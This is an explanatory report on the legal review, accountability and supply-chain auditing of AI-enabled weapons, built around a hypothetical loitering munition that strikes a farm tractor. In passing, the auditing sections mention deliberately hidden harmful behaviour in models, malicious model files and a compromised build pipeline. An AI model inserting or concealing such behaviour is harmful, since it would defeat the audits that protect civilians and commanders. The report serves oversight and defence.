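Developers can freeze a model, which means that they fix its internal settings so that it stops learning before anyone uses it. The version in the field is then the version that testers examined. Soldiers can confirm this by computing a short digital fingerprint of the software file and comparing it with the fingerprint of the approved version, since any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different one. (This check cannot reveal a fault that a supplier built in before approval.)

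A frozen model cannot adapt, so if the enemy starts to cover tanks with branches, the software will keep missing them until developers retrain it. This is a serious disadvantage in a war where both sides change their equipment every few weeks. Each update also produces a different model, which may need a new legal review, and the old trials are no longer proof of how it behaves. To support the claim "below 0.1 per cent" for every monthly update, an army would need about 36,000 clean trials a year, unless it could show that some earlier evidence still applied. Commanders under pressure might skip the tests or keep using an outdated model, and both are dangerous.

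A weapon with a frozen model can still behave differently if someone changes its maps, its list of targets or the confidence level at which it may attack, so an approval should cover these too. A frozen model will normally give the same answer to the same image, but it will hardly ever see the same image twice in battle.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Investigators can reconstruct an attack only if the records survive and nobody has altered them. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident by storing in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint after the change, so the army also has to send copies of the latest fingerprint during the mission to someone outside that person's control.

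A useful log for the munition would include the images that led to a match, the label and confidence level, the munition's estimated position, the software version, the commander's limits, and every command it received or rejected. The explosion would destroy most of this. The munition could transmit the log before it strikes, but images need a lot of bandwidth, the transmission may give away its position, and jamming would block it in the very missions that nobody could supervise. A compromise would be to send a few images and a short summary just before the dive, and to store the rest on drones that are meant to return.

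An enemy who captures a log could also learn from it what the software looks for and how to deceive it. Encryption reduces this risk, but investigators will then need the keys, perhaps years later. Even a complete and unaltered log will contain a false position if the munition calculated its position from false satellite signals, and investigators will need other sources to discover the error.

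## Who reviews the weapon and who answers for its errors

Test results and logs protect civilians only if someone has the job of reading them and the power to act on them. Before a weapon enters service, the lawyers who review it do much of that job. After a mistaken strike, the job passes to investigators and perhaps to a court.

### The review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state party to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts when a state begins to study or develop the weapon, and it also covers weapons the state buys. A buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another country's review, as Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*.

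Each state chooses who carries out the review. Some have a standing committee, while others leave it to one official. The reviewers must know the law and understand the technology well enough to judge the test results, so they usually consult engineers and other specialists. At a 2016 round table co-organised by the ICRC, a Belgian military lawyer listed the questions that reviewers ask:

- Is the weapon indiscriminate by nature?
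- Is it of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?
- Does any specific rule prohibit or restrict it?

Reviewers can reject the weapon, approve it, or approve it with restrictions. Buchan describes an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. However, the law does not set an acceptable error rate. Practitioners whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted could not say in general whether a weapon that misidentifies its target 5 per cent of the time should be approved.

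States also disagree about how much a review should cover. The United States and some scholars think that distinction and proportionality are mostly for the user to apply, because almost any weapon can be used lawfully somewhere. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that this works for autonomous weapons, since engineers build part of the targeting judgement into the software long before an attack. Buchan argues that decision-support systems such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel also need a review because they help people choose targets, even though people make the final decision. But the United States reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", so a targeting program could go without a US legal review if officials did not class it as part of a weapon.

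The larger weakness is that most states don't seem to review weapons at all. An ICRC lawyer told the 2016 round table that only 15 to 20 states were known to conduct their own reviews, although 174 had joined the protocol. Buchan still gives a figure of fewer than 20, citing a 2019 article. The count includes the United States and Israel, which have not joined the protocol and review weapons as a matter of policy. Other states may review weapons in secret, but many rely on manufacturers' information or other countries' reviews.

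Governments seldom publish the results of weapons reviews, because a review can reveal what a weapon does and where it fails. The ICRC asks states to share their procedures but not necessarily the outcomes, so outsiders can learn that a committee exists but not whether it has ever rejected a weapon. When states drafted the protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series*, but the idea won little support. The campaign group Article 36 has since suggested more modest changes, such as publishing some results and involving independent bodies in enforcement.

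### When the software changes after approval

A munition's software may change every month, unlike a rifle, which will be much the same ten years after it passes review. Sanders and Copeland (2020) therefore argue in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a review tied to the purchase is too narrow. They want lawyers involved from the design stage until the weapon leaves service.

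Boulanin and colleagues list four events that call for a review:

- a state acquires the weapon for the first time, even if other states already use it
- the state accepts a new legal obligation that affects the weapon
- the state modifies the weapon sufficiently
- new information emerges about its performance or effects

If states agree a binding protocol on autonomous weapons after 2028, its parties would have to repeat the legal review of every such weapon they own. Reviews triggered by modifications are harder to settle, because nobody has agreed what counts as "sufficiently" modified for software. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, and rejects the view that reviews must be continuous. Letting a program that defends an army's own network pursue attackers into their networks would count as a material change, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not.

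The size of an update is a poor guide to whether it is material. A programmer who lowers the confidence level for an attack from 90 to 80 per cent changes one number, but the munition may then strike many more civilian vehicles. Rewriting the battery controller could change thousands of lines of code without affecting targeting. Rather than judge updates by size, an army could run every new version through the same tests and send it to the lawyers if its errors increased or if it began to match objects that the old version ignored. Somebody would still have to choose the tests, and the tests would miss any mistake that nobody had thought to look for.

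Whether a modified weapon needs a new review is hardest to decide when its software retrains itself. Several states have told the GGE that a weapon must not override limits set by a commander. They have said much less about recognition software that an army retrains between missions with images from the last one. States deleted the clause on new reviews from the GGE draft, so each party to Additional Protocol I still decides for itself what counts as new under Article 36.

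### A mistaken strike, person by person

A hypothetical case shows how responsibility can spread. Lawyers approve a loitering munition for use against armoured vehicles, but not over working farmland. Enemy crews later start covering their tanks with branches, so the manufacturer retrains the software to recognise the camouflaged tanks. The army's programme office classes the update as maintenance and does not tell the lawyers. Two years after the approval, a munition dives on a tractor pulling a trailer of brushwood and kills a farmer and two children.

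To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must prove a serious violation of IHL, the criminal conduct, the required state of mind, and a recognised form of participation, such as committing, ordering or assisting the crime. The state of mind is usually the hardest to prove. Additional Protocol I covers attacks on civilians made "wilfully". In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this includes recklessness, where a person knowingly takes a serious risk, but not negligence, where the person should have noticed the risk but did not. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge.

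The developer trained the new version on thousands of pictures of tanks under branches and none of farm trailers. This was careless, but prosecutors would have to show that the developer assisted someone else's crime and, under the Rome Statute, did so for the purpose of facilitating it. They might also have to link work done in peacetime to an armed conflict that began later. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states want developers to be criminally responsible, and conclude that holding them responsible may require new rules.

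During the trials, the software labelled 3 of 20 brushwood trailers as tanks. The tester recorded this in an annex that nobody at the programme office read. The tester did the job by reporting the fault, so there would be little to prosecute. If the tester had hidden the result, a national court might convict the tester of fraud or misconduct, but a war crimes charge would still require proof that the tester meant to assist an unlawful attack.

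The reviewing lawyer never saw the update. Article 36 binds the state and does not make it a crime for a lawyer to review a weapon badly, so prosecutors would need evidence that the lawyer knowingly helped somebody attack civilians. The programme manager's decision that no lawyer needed to review the update was the more important failure. Boulanin and colleagues see a related danger that the lawyer who reviews the weapon and the commander's legal adviser may each assume the other will catch a problem.

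The commander knew about the farmland restriction but had a six-week-old report that the farmers had fled. They had come back for the harvest. Prosecutors would have to prove that the commander intended to hit civilians or, if the court accepted recklessness, knew of a serious risk to them and launched anyway. A sergeant's email that morning about tractors in the fields could decide the case. Without it, the commander may only have failed to take precautions, which IHL treaties do not clearly make a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, such a failure can form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, but some states have not included that crime in their own law.

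Prosecutors could also try to convict a commander under the doctrine of command responsibility. They would have to prove that the commander had effective control over a subordinate, knew or should have known that the subordinate was committing or about to commit a crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime.

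The trailer was visible on the operator's screen for six seconds before the dive, labelled "armoured vehicle", and the operator did not press abort. Prosecutors would have to prove that the operator recognised a civilian vehicle, had time to stop the attack and chose not to. They would also have to show that this failure to act was a crime, and a scholar cited by Boulanin and colleagues notes that the Rome Statute has no general provision on committing crimes by omission.

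### Is there a responsibility gap?

On these facts, three people are dead, several others made mistakes, and probably nobody is guilty of a war crime. Philosophers had predicted something like this. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and control it. The makers and users of a machine that learns may be unable to do either, which leaves a "responsibility gap". In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow similarly argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a fully autonomous weapon. Blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in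 it.

The tractor case only partly fits the argument. The munition did not develop aims of its own or learn anything after it left the factory. Its fault was in the training images, a tester found it, and a manager could have prevented the strike by reading an annex. People had the knowledge that Matthias thought would be missing, but no single person had all of it, which is also why the munition fails the tracing condition. An army can close that kind of gap by deciding who must read the test results and who may release an update.

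Responsibility is harder to assign if nobody could have found the fault. But a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and launches it near civilians may be reckless about the kind of accident that follows. Whether the law leaves a responsibility gap therefore depends heavily on whether courts accept recklessness as sufficient for guilt. If they do, they will have to decide how high a known error rate must be before launching the weapon is criminal, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing. Because recklessness depends on what people knew, a commander who avoids reading test reports is, perversely, harder to convict than one who reads them carefully. Campaigners propose a treaty duty to understand the weapon, which would make that ignorance itself a breach.

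Ordinary weapons leave similar gaps in responsibility. After the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against a criminal investigation. It thought the aircrew should not be held responsible because others had given them the wrong target, nor senior leaders because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded others, and the United States paid compensation to China and to the victims.

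That outcome shows why the state's responsibility matters as well as the individual's. A state can be responsible for what its officials did or failed to do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In the tractor case, the army could argue that it made an honest mistake and so broke no rule. It could also invoke *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. Both arguments look weak. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a state is presumed responsible for effects that its agents could reasonably have foreseen, and the tester's annex described the effect in this case. A state also cannot invoke *force majeure* if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it.

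If the tester worked for the manufacturer and kept the annex there, the state would have a better defence. If no test had revealed the problem, the strike might count as a true accident, for which many lawyers think a state is not responsible. Some scholars therefore propose strict liability, under which a state would pay for the harm its autonomous weapons cause whether or not anyone was at fault. This would compensate the farmer's relatives and give armies a reason to keep such weapons away from farms. It would not satisfy people who want someone punished. A state that refused to pay could also be hard to bring before an international court, because those courts generally need the state's consent.

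### When the nearest person takes the blame

The high standard of proof in criminal law would probably protect the operator from a war crimes conviction, but it offers less protection from dismissal, a disciplinary hearing or criticism in the press. The operator was the last person who could have stopped the strike, and a failure to abort is easier to explain to the public than a gap in the training data.

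The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, after which many people blamed the control room staff. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

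Elish's point does not excuse an operator who was watching a film instead of the screen. But it does mean that investigators should first find out what the operator could see, how long the abort command took to arrive, and how many other munitions the same person was supervising. Armies also have reason to question their own motives for adding an approval button, because a button that gives the operator no real chance to catch a mistake mainly determines in advance who will be blamed.

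British policy recognises this risk. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) states that the behaviour of such systems "is not solely the responsibility of the operator". Those who govern a project must identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, including whether the training data was correct. For the invented munition, they would have to name someone responsible for the lack of farm trailer pictures in the training data.

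### Oversight in Britain and Australia

The British directive applies to all military AI, from office software to weapons. It requires legal advice at the start of a project and at any relevant later stage. If the context of use changes, officials must check again how people exercise control and who is accountable. This would apply if a munition approved for open country were used over farmland. Under their own policy, published in 2016 and quoted by Buchan, British weapon reviewers also conduct a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. That policy is stricter than Buchan's own test, at least on paper.

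Every major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance by 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The UK government says accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine" (*Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*).

It is less clear how well this works in practice. The directive's cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development. Under the note, teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. Outside scrutiny comes partly from an advisory panel of academics, industry figures and campaigners, including Richard Moyes. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the panel met that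 December for the first time since February, without a confirmed permanent chair. Members asked to meet more often and wanted operators to have established ways to disagree with a machine. The panel can advise the ministry but, as far as the minutes show, it does not approve or reject weapons.

Australia has concentrated on the legal review itself. In 2024 its defence department published a guide that extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including time in service. The Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* describes a three-stage approach of this kind. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires, then decide whether the finished weapon is lawful, and then monitor whether it stays lawful. In the tractor case, a lawyer in the third stage should have seen the update if the programme office had to report it.

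Australia has also tried to spread the practice by convening a third expert meeting on these reviews in Geneva with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the meeting. Australia's March 2026 defence AI policy commits the department to Article 36 reviews of AI in weapons, though The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) says the policy reads more like a statement of intent. Both countries now have more detailed procedures than Article 36 requires, but in both the defence ministry supervises itself.

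### What an investigator would need

Investigators of the tractor strike would have to work out whether a technical fault, human misconduct or enemy interference caused it, and all three can look alike from outside. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a commander could disguise a deliberate or reckless attack as a malfunction, and that an enemy could cause a real malfunction by feeding the weapon false signals or corrupting its data. The evidence would be spread among several organisations.

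| Question | Record needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which software was running, and what did it detect? | Software version, images and position from the flight | The unit that launched it |
| Why did it confuse a trailer with a tank? | Training data and notes on each update | The manufacturer |
| Did anyone know? | Full test results, including annexes | The tester and programme office |
| Was this version approved for this place? | The legal review, its restrictions, and the decision to skip a new one | The defence ministry |
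| What did the commander know? | Maps, intelligence, messages and the limits set before launch | The headquarters |
| Could the operator have stopped it? | A recording of the screen, with delays and commands | The control station |

International law does not guarantee that these records will exist. States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, but no general treaty rule lists the data an army has to keep from an autonomous weapon. Article 36 does not specify what records a reviewer must keep or for how long. Boulanin and colleagues suggested in 2021 that states discuss an electronic paper trail for decisions and "black-box" recorders on weapons. In 2026 the GGE deleted the word "traceable" from its report.

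National rules fill some of the gaps. The British directive requires clear lines of responsibility and, when officials assess the risk as major or worse, calls for them to record why they chose AI over existing technology. But in December 2025, members of the British panel were still suggesting that future doctrine should look at how to track the many small decisions informed by different AI systems, and how people had checked them. This matters for the tractor strike because the munition's software may not have been the only software involved. If another program had summarised the intelligence reports and left out the farmers' return, even a complete log from the munition would not show that mistake.

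## What a supply-chain audit of military AI would have to establish

Even the manufacturer may not be able to explain fully why the munition's software labelled a trailer of brushwood as a tank, because companies often start from a model that somebody else trained and pay contractors to label the photographs they add. If nobody knows which photographs the software was trained on or who recently changed it, nobody can tell a commander who asks before a launch that farm trailers might confuse it.

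Supporters of a treaty count this knowledge as part of human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of that control, and the ICRC told states in August that duties to test a weapon throughout its life are essential to making control meaningful. A supply-chain audit could provide some of the evidence. Auditors would trace each part of the weapon to its source and find out who made it, what they made it from, and whether anyone has altered it since.

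### Eight layers of one munition

In the hypothetical munition, a camera sends pictures to a small processor, which runs the recognition model using free, publicly available software libraries. The manufacturer started with a model that another company had pretrained on millions of general pictures, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a smaller set of military photographs. Engineers fitted the model into the munition, and the army has installed updates since.

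| Layer | What auditors have to find out | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Is this the chip the army tested, with firmware it approved? | Hardware bill of materials, purchase records, signed firmware, inspection of sample chips |
| Camera | Does it produce the same kind of picture as the cameras that took the training images? | Part numbers, calibration records, comparison shots |
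| Open-source libraries | Which packages and versions does the munition contain, and do they have known flaws? | Software bill of materials, checked against databases of flaws |
| Pretrained model | Who trained it, on what, and from which earlier models? | A signed statement from its producer, if there is one |
| Training images and labels | Where do the pictures come from, who labelled them, and what is missing? | The images, the labelling instructions, a second labelling of a sample |
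| Fine-tuning | Which images, code and settings produced this version? | A signed training record |
| Integration | Does the munition carry the model that testers examined, and what confidence level triggers an attack? | Fingerprints of the files, the settings, tests on the finished munition |
| Field updates | Who has changed what since the legal review, and who approved it? | A signed update log, compared with munitions from the depot |

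The libraries are the largest layer by volume. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured 48 open-source projects that organisations use to build and run AI. These projects declare 4,664 packages, and including those packages' own dependencies brings the total to 11,508. The projects and packages together contain about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines in the packages for every line in the projects. A munition would carry only a small fraction of this code. But the manufacturer's training computers might use much of it, and someone who tampered with those computers could alter the model.

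Model files can also be dangerous because some contain program code. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, could run malicious code on any computer that loaded them.

Training images are easier to audit than the model because people can look at them. If auditors relabel 1,000 randomly chosen photographs out of 42,000 and find 30 wrong labels, then about 3 per cent of all labels are probably wrong (between 2 and 4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence). They also need to read the labelling instructions. If the instructions are to mark every tracked vehicle as armoured, contractors who follow them correctly will mislabel a combine harvester on tracks. Auditors cannot tell from a random sample what the collection lacks, so someone who knows the countryside has to look for gaps, such as the absence of farm trailers.

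At the integration stage, engineers often have to shrink a model before it will run on a processor small enough for a munition. One method, quantisation, stores the model's numbers less precisely. This can change its outputs in borderline cases, yet the smaller version often keeps the original model's name. An error rate measured on the full-size model may therefore not apply to the version installed in the munition.

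### A list of ingredients

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. If someone discovers a flaw in a library that decodes images, an army can search its SBOMs for that library instead of writing to every supplier. The general guidance on what to include is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published in July with domestic and foreign partners. One of those partners, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

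An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models, datasets and training steps. In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on minimum contents for one, in seven groups of fields covering the list itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Tools for producing such lists are still at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) mentions several community projects exploring them.

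An entry for the munition's recognition model might look like this. The fields come from the G7 list, and the contents are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor might ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Vehicle recogniser 3.2 | Which version did the lawyers review? |
| Model producer | Manufacturer (fine-tuning); outside company (pretraining) | Will the outside company answer questions? |
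| Model hash value and algorithm | 7c1e…e90b, SHA-256 | Does a munition from the depot give the same value? |
| Model description: lineage | Fine-tuned from 3.1; original pretrained model, version unknown | Can anyone identify the original from its file? |
| Model description: limitations | Not tested in snow | Does the commander's checklist mention this? |
| Dataset provenance: fine-tuning | 42,000 drone photographs from two army ranges, April to August; labelled by a contractor | What would the camera see at harvest time? |
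| Dataset provenance: pretraining | Unknown | Which extra tests would make up for this? |
| Infrastructure hardware | Link to the flight computer's hardware bill of materials | Did testers use the same processor? |
| SBOM author and signature | Manufacturer; signed 14 September | Has anyone outside the company checked the list? |

The G7 guidance asks whoever writes the list to mark some missing items, such as an unavailable version number, as unknown. Auditors can use these entries to see where to test harder. A blank field could mean that the information does not exist, that the supplier refused to give it, or that somebody forgot to fill it in.

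Even a complete entry might not have prevented the tractor strike. It shows that the photographs came from army ranges in spring and summer, which could prompt a careful reader to ask about farms, but it doesn't mention trailers. The G7's examples of dataset statistics are measures such as the mean and median. An army would learn more from a count of photographs by object, season and weather, but would probably have to ask for it separately.

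The working group also considered a field for how much a system decides by itself, but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through other rules. This is a serious omission for a weapon, because the same recogniser could suggest vehicles to an officer in a command post or trigger a munition's dive, and the model's entry could look identical in both cases.

The G7 list is voluntary, and the working group accepts that an AIBOM alone is not enough to secure a supply chain. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the list to change further as the technology develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

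### From a fingerprint to a signed history

A supplier can write anything in an AIBOM. Auditors need to know that the list describes the software in front of them and that nobody has changed either one. Engineers can provide this with the same kind of digital fingerprint, or hash, that soldiers can use to recognise a frozen model. For version 3.2, it might work as follows:

1. The manufacturer finishes training the model and computes the fingerprint of the file.
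2. Its training computers write a statement containing that fingerprint, the fingerprints of the image set and training code, the settings, and the start and end times. This record of how the file came about is its build provenance.
3. The computers sign the statement with a secret key, which turns it into an attestation. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the signature is valid and that nobody has edited the statement since.
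4. The army computes the fingerprint of the file it received. If this differs from the one in the attestation, the file is damaged or somebody has replaced it, and the army rejects it.
5. Army engineers compare the statement with their own rules, for example that only approved image sets may go into a targeting model.
6. The munition's processor checks the signature once more before it installs the file, so that nobody can load an unapproved version in the field.

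*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that would automate much of the army's part in this. The proposal is for language models, but the same steps would suit a recognition model. Suppliers would sign claims about the model's training and release, such as whether the file contains program code and which security scans it has passed. The gate would then admit the file, block it, or quarantine it until a person has looked at it, and would record the reasons. It would quarantine an unsigned file in a format that can run code when loaded.

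Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate. They plan to measure how long it delays each file and how often it stops harmless ones. Both figures would matter in wartime, because a unit waiting for an urgent update might be tempted to switch the gate off.

These methods prove less than their names suggest. A matching fingerprint proves that two files are the same. A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this exact file, which is good evidence of its origin unless someone has stolen the key. A provenance record contains what the signer's computers reported about the file's ingredients and how the file was made, so it is only as reliable as those computers.

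Early in 2026, attackers used a compromised component in the automated build system of LiteLLM, a software library for working with language models, to publish a release that stole users' credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a build system under an attacker's control can still issue valid signatures, because the legitimate system did produce the file. In their view, attestation moves the need for trust from the file to whoever vouches for it. Besides checking the signatures, auditors of the munition would therefore have to examine the manufacturer's training computers and find out who can use the signing key.

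### Genuine software that makes mistakes

The software that learned to detect mud instead of armoured vehicles could have passed all of these checks. The developers chose its training images themselves, its training record could have been accurate, and the file on the munition could have matched the signed original. An integrity check would only have confirmed that the faulty model had not been altered before the army received it.

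Only tests can reveal such a fault, but the tests also depend on integrity. If an army owns 5,000 munitions and runs 3,000 trials on one of them without finding a fault, the result applies to the other 4,999 only if they carry the same model, settings and type of camera. Comparing fingerprints can establish this for the software in minutes.

Someone may also have deliberately put harmful behaviour into a model, and standard tests can miss it. Tan and colleagues accept that neither integrity checks nor file scans can rule this out, and suggest that tests designed for the particular task may be needed. A model's origin therefore matters even when its test results are excellent, because auditors who cannot exclude hidden behaviour by testing can at least establish who had the opportunity to introduce it. An army may decide not to use a model whose history has gaps. A pretrained model of unknown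 version, like the one in the munition's AIBOM, would be an obvious candidate for replacement.

### Why ordinary software is easier to audit

A programmer can read the code that controls the munition's battery and work out what it will do. The recognition model consists of millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell by reading them how it will label a trailer. Its behaviour depends on the training data, so an auditor who receives the model without the data has very little to inspect.

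With ordinary software, an independent engineer can also rebuild the program from its source code and, if the developers have prepared for this, get an identical file. A different fingerprint is then a sign of tampering. This does not work for training a model, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. With rounding to three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 becomes 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the 4s together first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 becomes 1,010. Training chips carry out many operations at once, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the tiny differences build up over millions of steps. Two runs with the same images and settings will therefore produce different models even without tampering, and auditors can conclude nothing from a difference in fingerprints.

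Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing what auditors have to take on trust. Preparing the images, quantising the finished model and converting its format can give the same result every time, so auditors could repeat these steps and compare fingerprints. They would have to rely on a signed statement only for the training.

Auditors could also repeat the training several times and compare the new models' behavior with the delivered model's. If ten new models each label between 2 and 5 of 500 farm trailers as tanks, but the delivered model labels 60, the training record is probably wrong or incomplete. Auditors could afford this for a small recognition model if the manufacturer handed over its images and code, but hardly for a large pretrained one. The comparison would reveal only differences in the behavior they chose to test. Processors that produce verifiable records of what they have run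 may eventually help, though not yet for the largest training runs.

A model can also have several ancestors. Engineers may train a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model inherits faults from both the larger model and the pictures they used. They may also average two models into one. If the army fine-tunes its recogniser every month, each time starting from the previous version, after a year the current model has twelve earlier versions and twelve sets of update images in its ancestry, and a fault in any of them could still affect it.

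It is just as important to trace forward from a dataset to the models trained on it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures that developers had used to train widely used image generators. It recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, but no software linked the collection to all the models derived from it. An army that found faulty photographs in its training data would need such links to know which munitions to withdraw from use.

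Targeting software in a command post may be even harder to audit if it relies on a model running on a supplier's computers. The army then has no file to fingerprint, and the supplier can change the model without telling anyone. In one test that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months.

Removing such a model can also be difficult. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites press reports that the American armed forces have struggled to remove Anthropic's Claude models from mission-critical systems. The administration had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, after it refused to loosen restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Checks of origin or integrity would not have covered this dispute, which was about terms of use.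 An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for each system would have helped officials find the models, but would not have helped replace them.

American purchasing rules reflect the difference between AI and conventional software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took two fictional projects through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software purchasing process. One was an AI system that recommends targets, and the other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner because its data had established owners and ordinary version control could trace each release.

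For the targeting system, the rules gave direct support in only one of five areas, testing, and even those details came from supplementary guidance. The rules were strong on general cybersecurity but did not clearly require a record linking each release to its data, training settings, model and final configuration. They left labelling standards to each programme office. If the system made a bad recommendation, officials might be unable to tell whether the cause was a flaw in the code, corrupted data, a tampered model or an untrustworthy supplier. One analyst with experience of defence purchasing made all these judgements, so another might have rated some areas differently. The lack of a clear requirement for the record is easier to verify than the ratings, because anyone can check the published rules.

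### Which parts belong to the weapon?

Auditors have to know what counts as part of a weapon before they can list its components. A munition might get its search area from command-post software that relies on video from a reconnaissance drone and a private company's digital map. The GGE's 2026 description of a lethal autonomous weapon system does not make clear whether any of these are part of the weapon.

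The December 2025 draft referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. A later version, which Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper on target selection, applied "functionally integrated" to the components instead. The September report requires only that weapons and components are "operating together". In EJIL: Talk!, Sari argues that the older language suggested a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. On that reading, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" could cover a much looser arrangement.

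The chair told delegates the new wording meant the same as the old, but governments welcomed it for opposite reasons. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Israel said it eased concern about the "potentially broad scope" of "functionally integrated". South Africa liked it because it reflected weapons that work as part of a "broader set of systems and capabilities". Israel also wanted the text to cover components that operate together *to* identify, select and engage a target, which would have tied the components more closely to that function. The adopted version depends on capability instead, which Sari thinks widens the scope considerably.

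Sari points out that a network's parts may change between strikes, which could leave auditors with many combinations to assess. An army with four types of drone, three analysis programs and five types of munition could combine them in 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 ways. Auditors could hardly examine all 60 as separate weapons, and the number would grow with every new type of drone.

Auditors could examine the 12 components individually and then test the 27 connections between them (12 between drones and programs, and 15 between programs and munitions). The connections need their own tests because two sound components can still represent the same data differently. For example, a program might report its confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 while a munition uses a scale of 0 to 1.

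An audit should include any component whose errors could change what the weapon strikes or whether it stops. These include the map, the hospital list and the command-post software, as well as the weather station if bad wind data could carry a missile into the next street. An audit limited to components the munition needs to operate would leave out the hospital list, even though an error in it could be far more dangerous than a fault in the engine. The G7's AIBOM has a field for data flows between components and outside services, which would give auditors a starting point.

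A state that reads the definition narrowly could limit the audit to the munition and leave out the software that directed its search. Under a broad reading, the makers of ordinary components might have to produce records they never expected to need, for the legal review as well as the audit. Under either reading, investigators of a particular strike would need to know which of the 60 combinations carried it out. Cesarano and Monperrus want AI systems to attach to every output the identifiers of the model, data and settings behind it, which mainstream systems do not yet do. If each drone, program and munition did this, investigators could trace a wrong strike to an outdated map and the company that made it, which may not have known the map was being used to guide weapons.

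## Who could audit military AI suppliers and what stands in the way

Investigators who trace a mistaken strike to an outdated map will learn little more if the company that made the map can refuse to open its records. International rules on autonomous weapons barely cover such companies. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting on 28 January at which the GGE's chair discussed the rolling text with states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaigners. One delegation asked for effective oversight of the weapons' development and supply chains, because design decisions can directly affect whether a weapon complies with IHL.

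The report that states adopted in September places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous weapons, according to *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a November study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. The study recommends continued legal review of weapons that change materially, tougher technical standards, and a formal channel for companies and outside experts to contribute to future rules.

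Continuous review would require more than the clause on new reviews that states deleted in September, but the duty would still fall on the state. A manufacturer that retrained a munition's software without telling the lawyers would break no rule unless its contract or national law required it to. Technical standards could apply to companies more directly, because a ministry can write them into a contract. The third proposal has a benefit and a drawback, because the companies know best where their software fails but also have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

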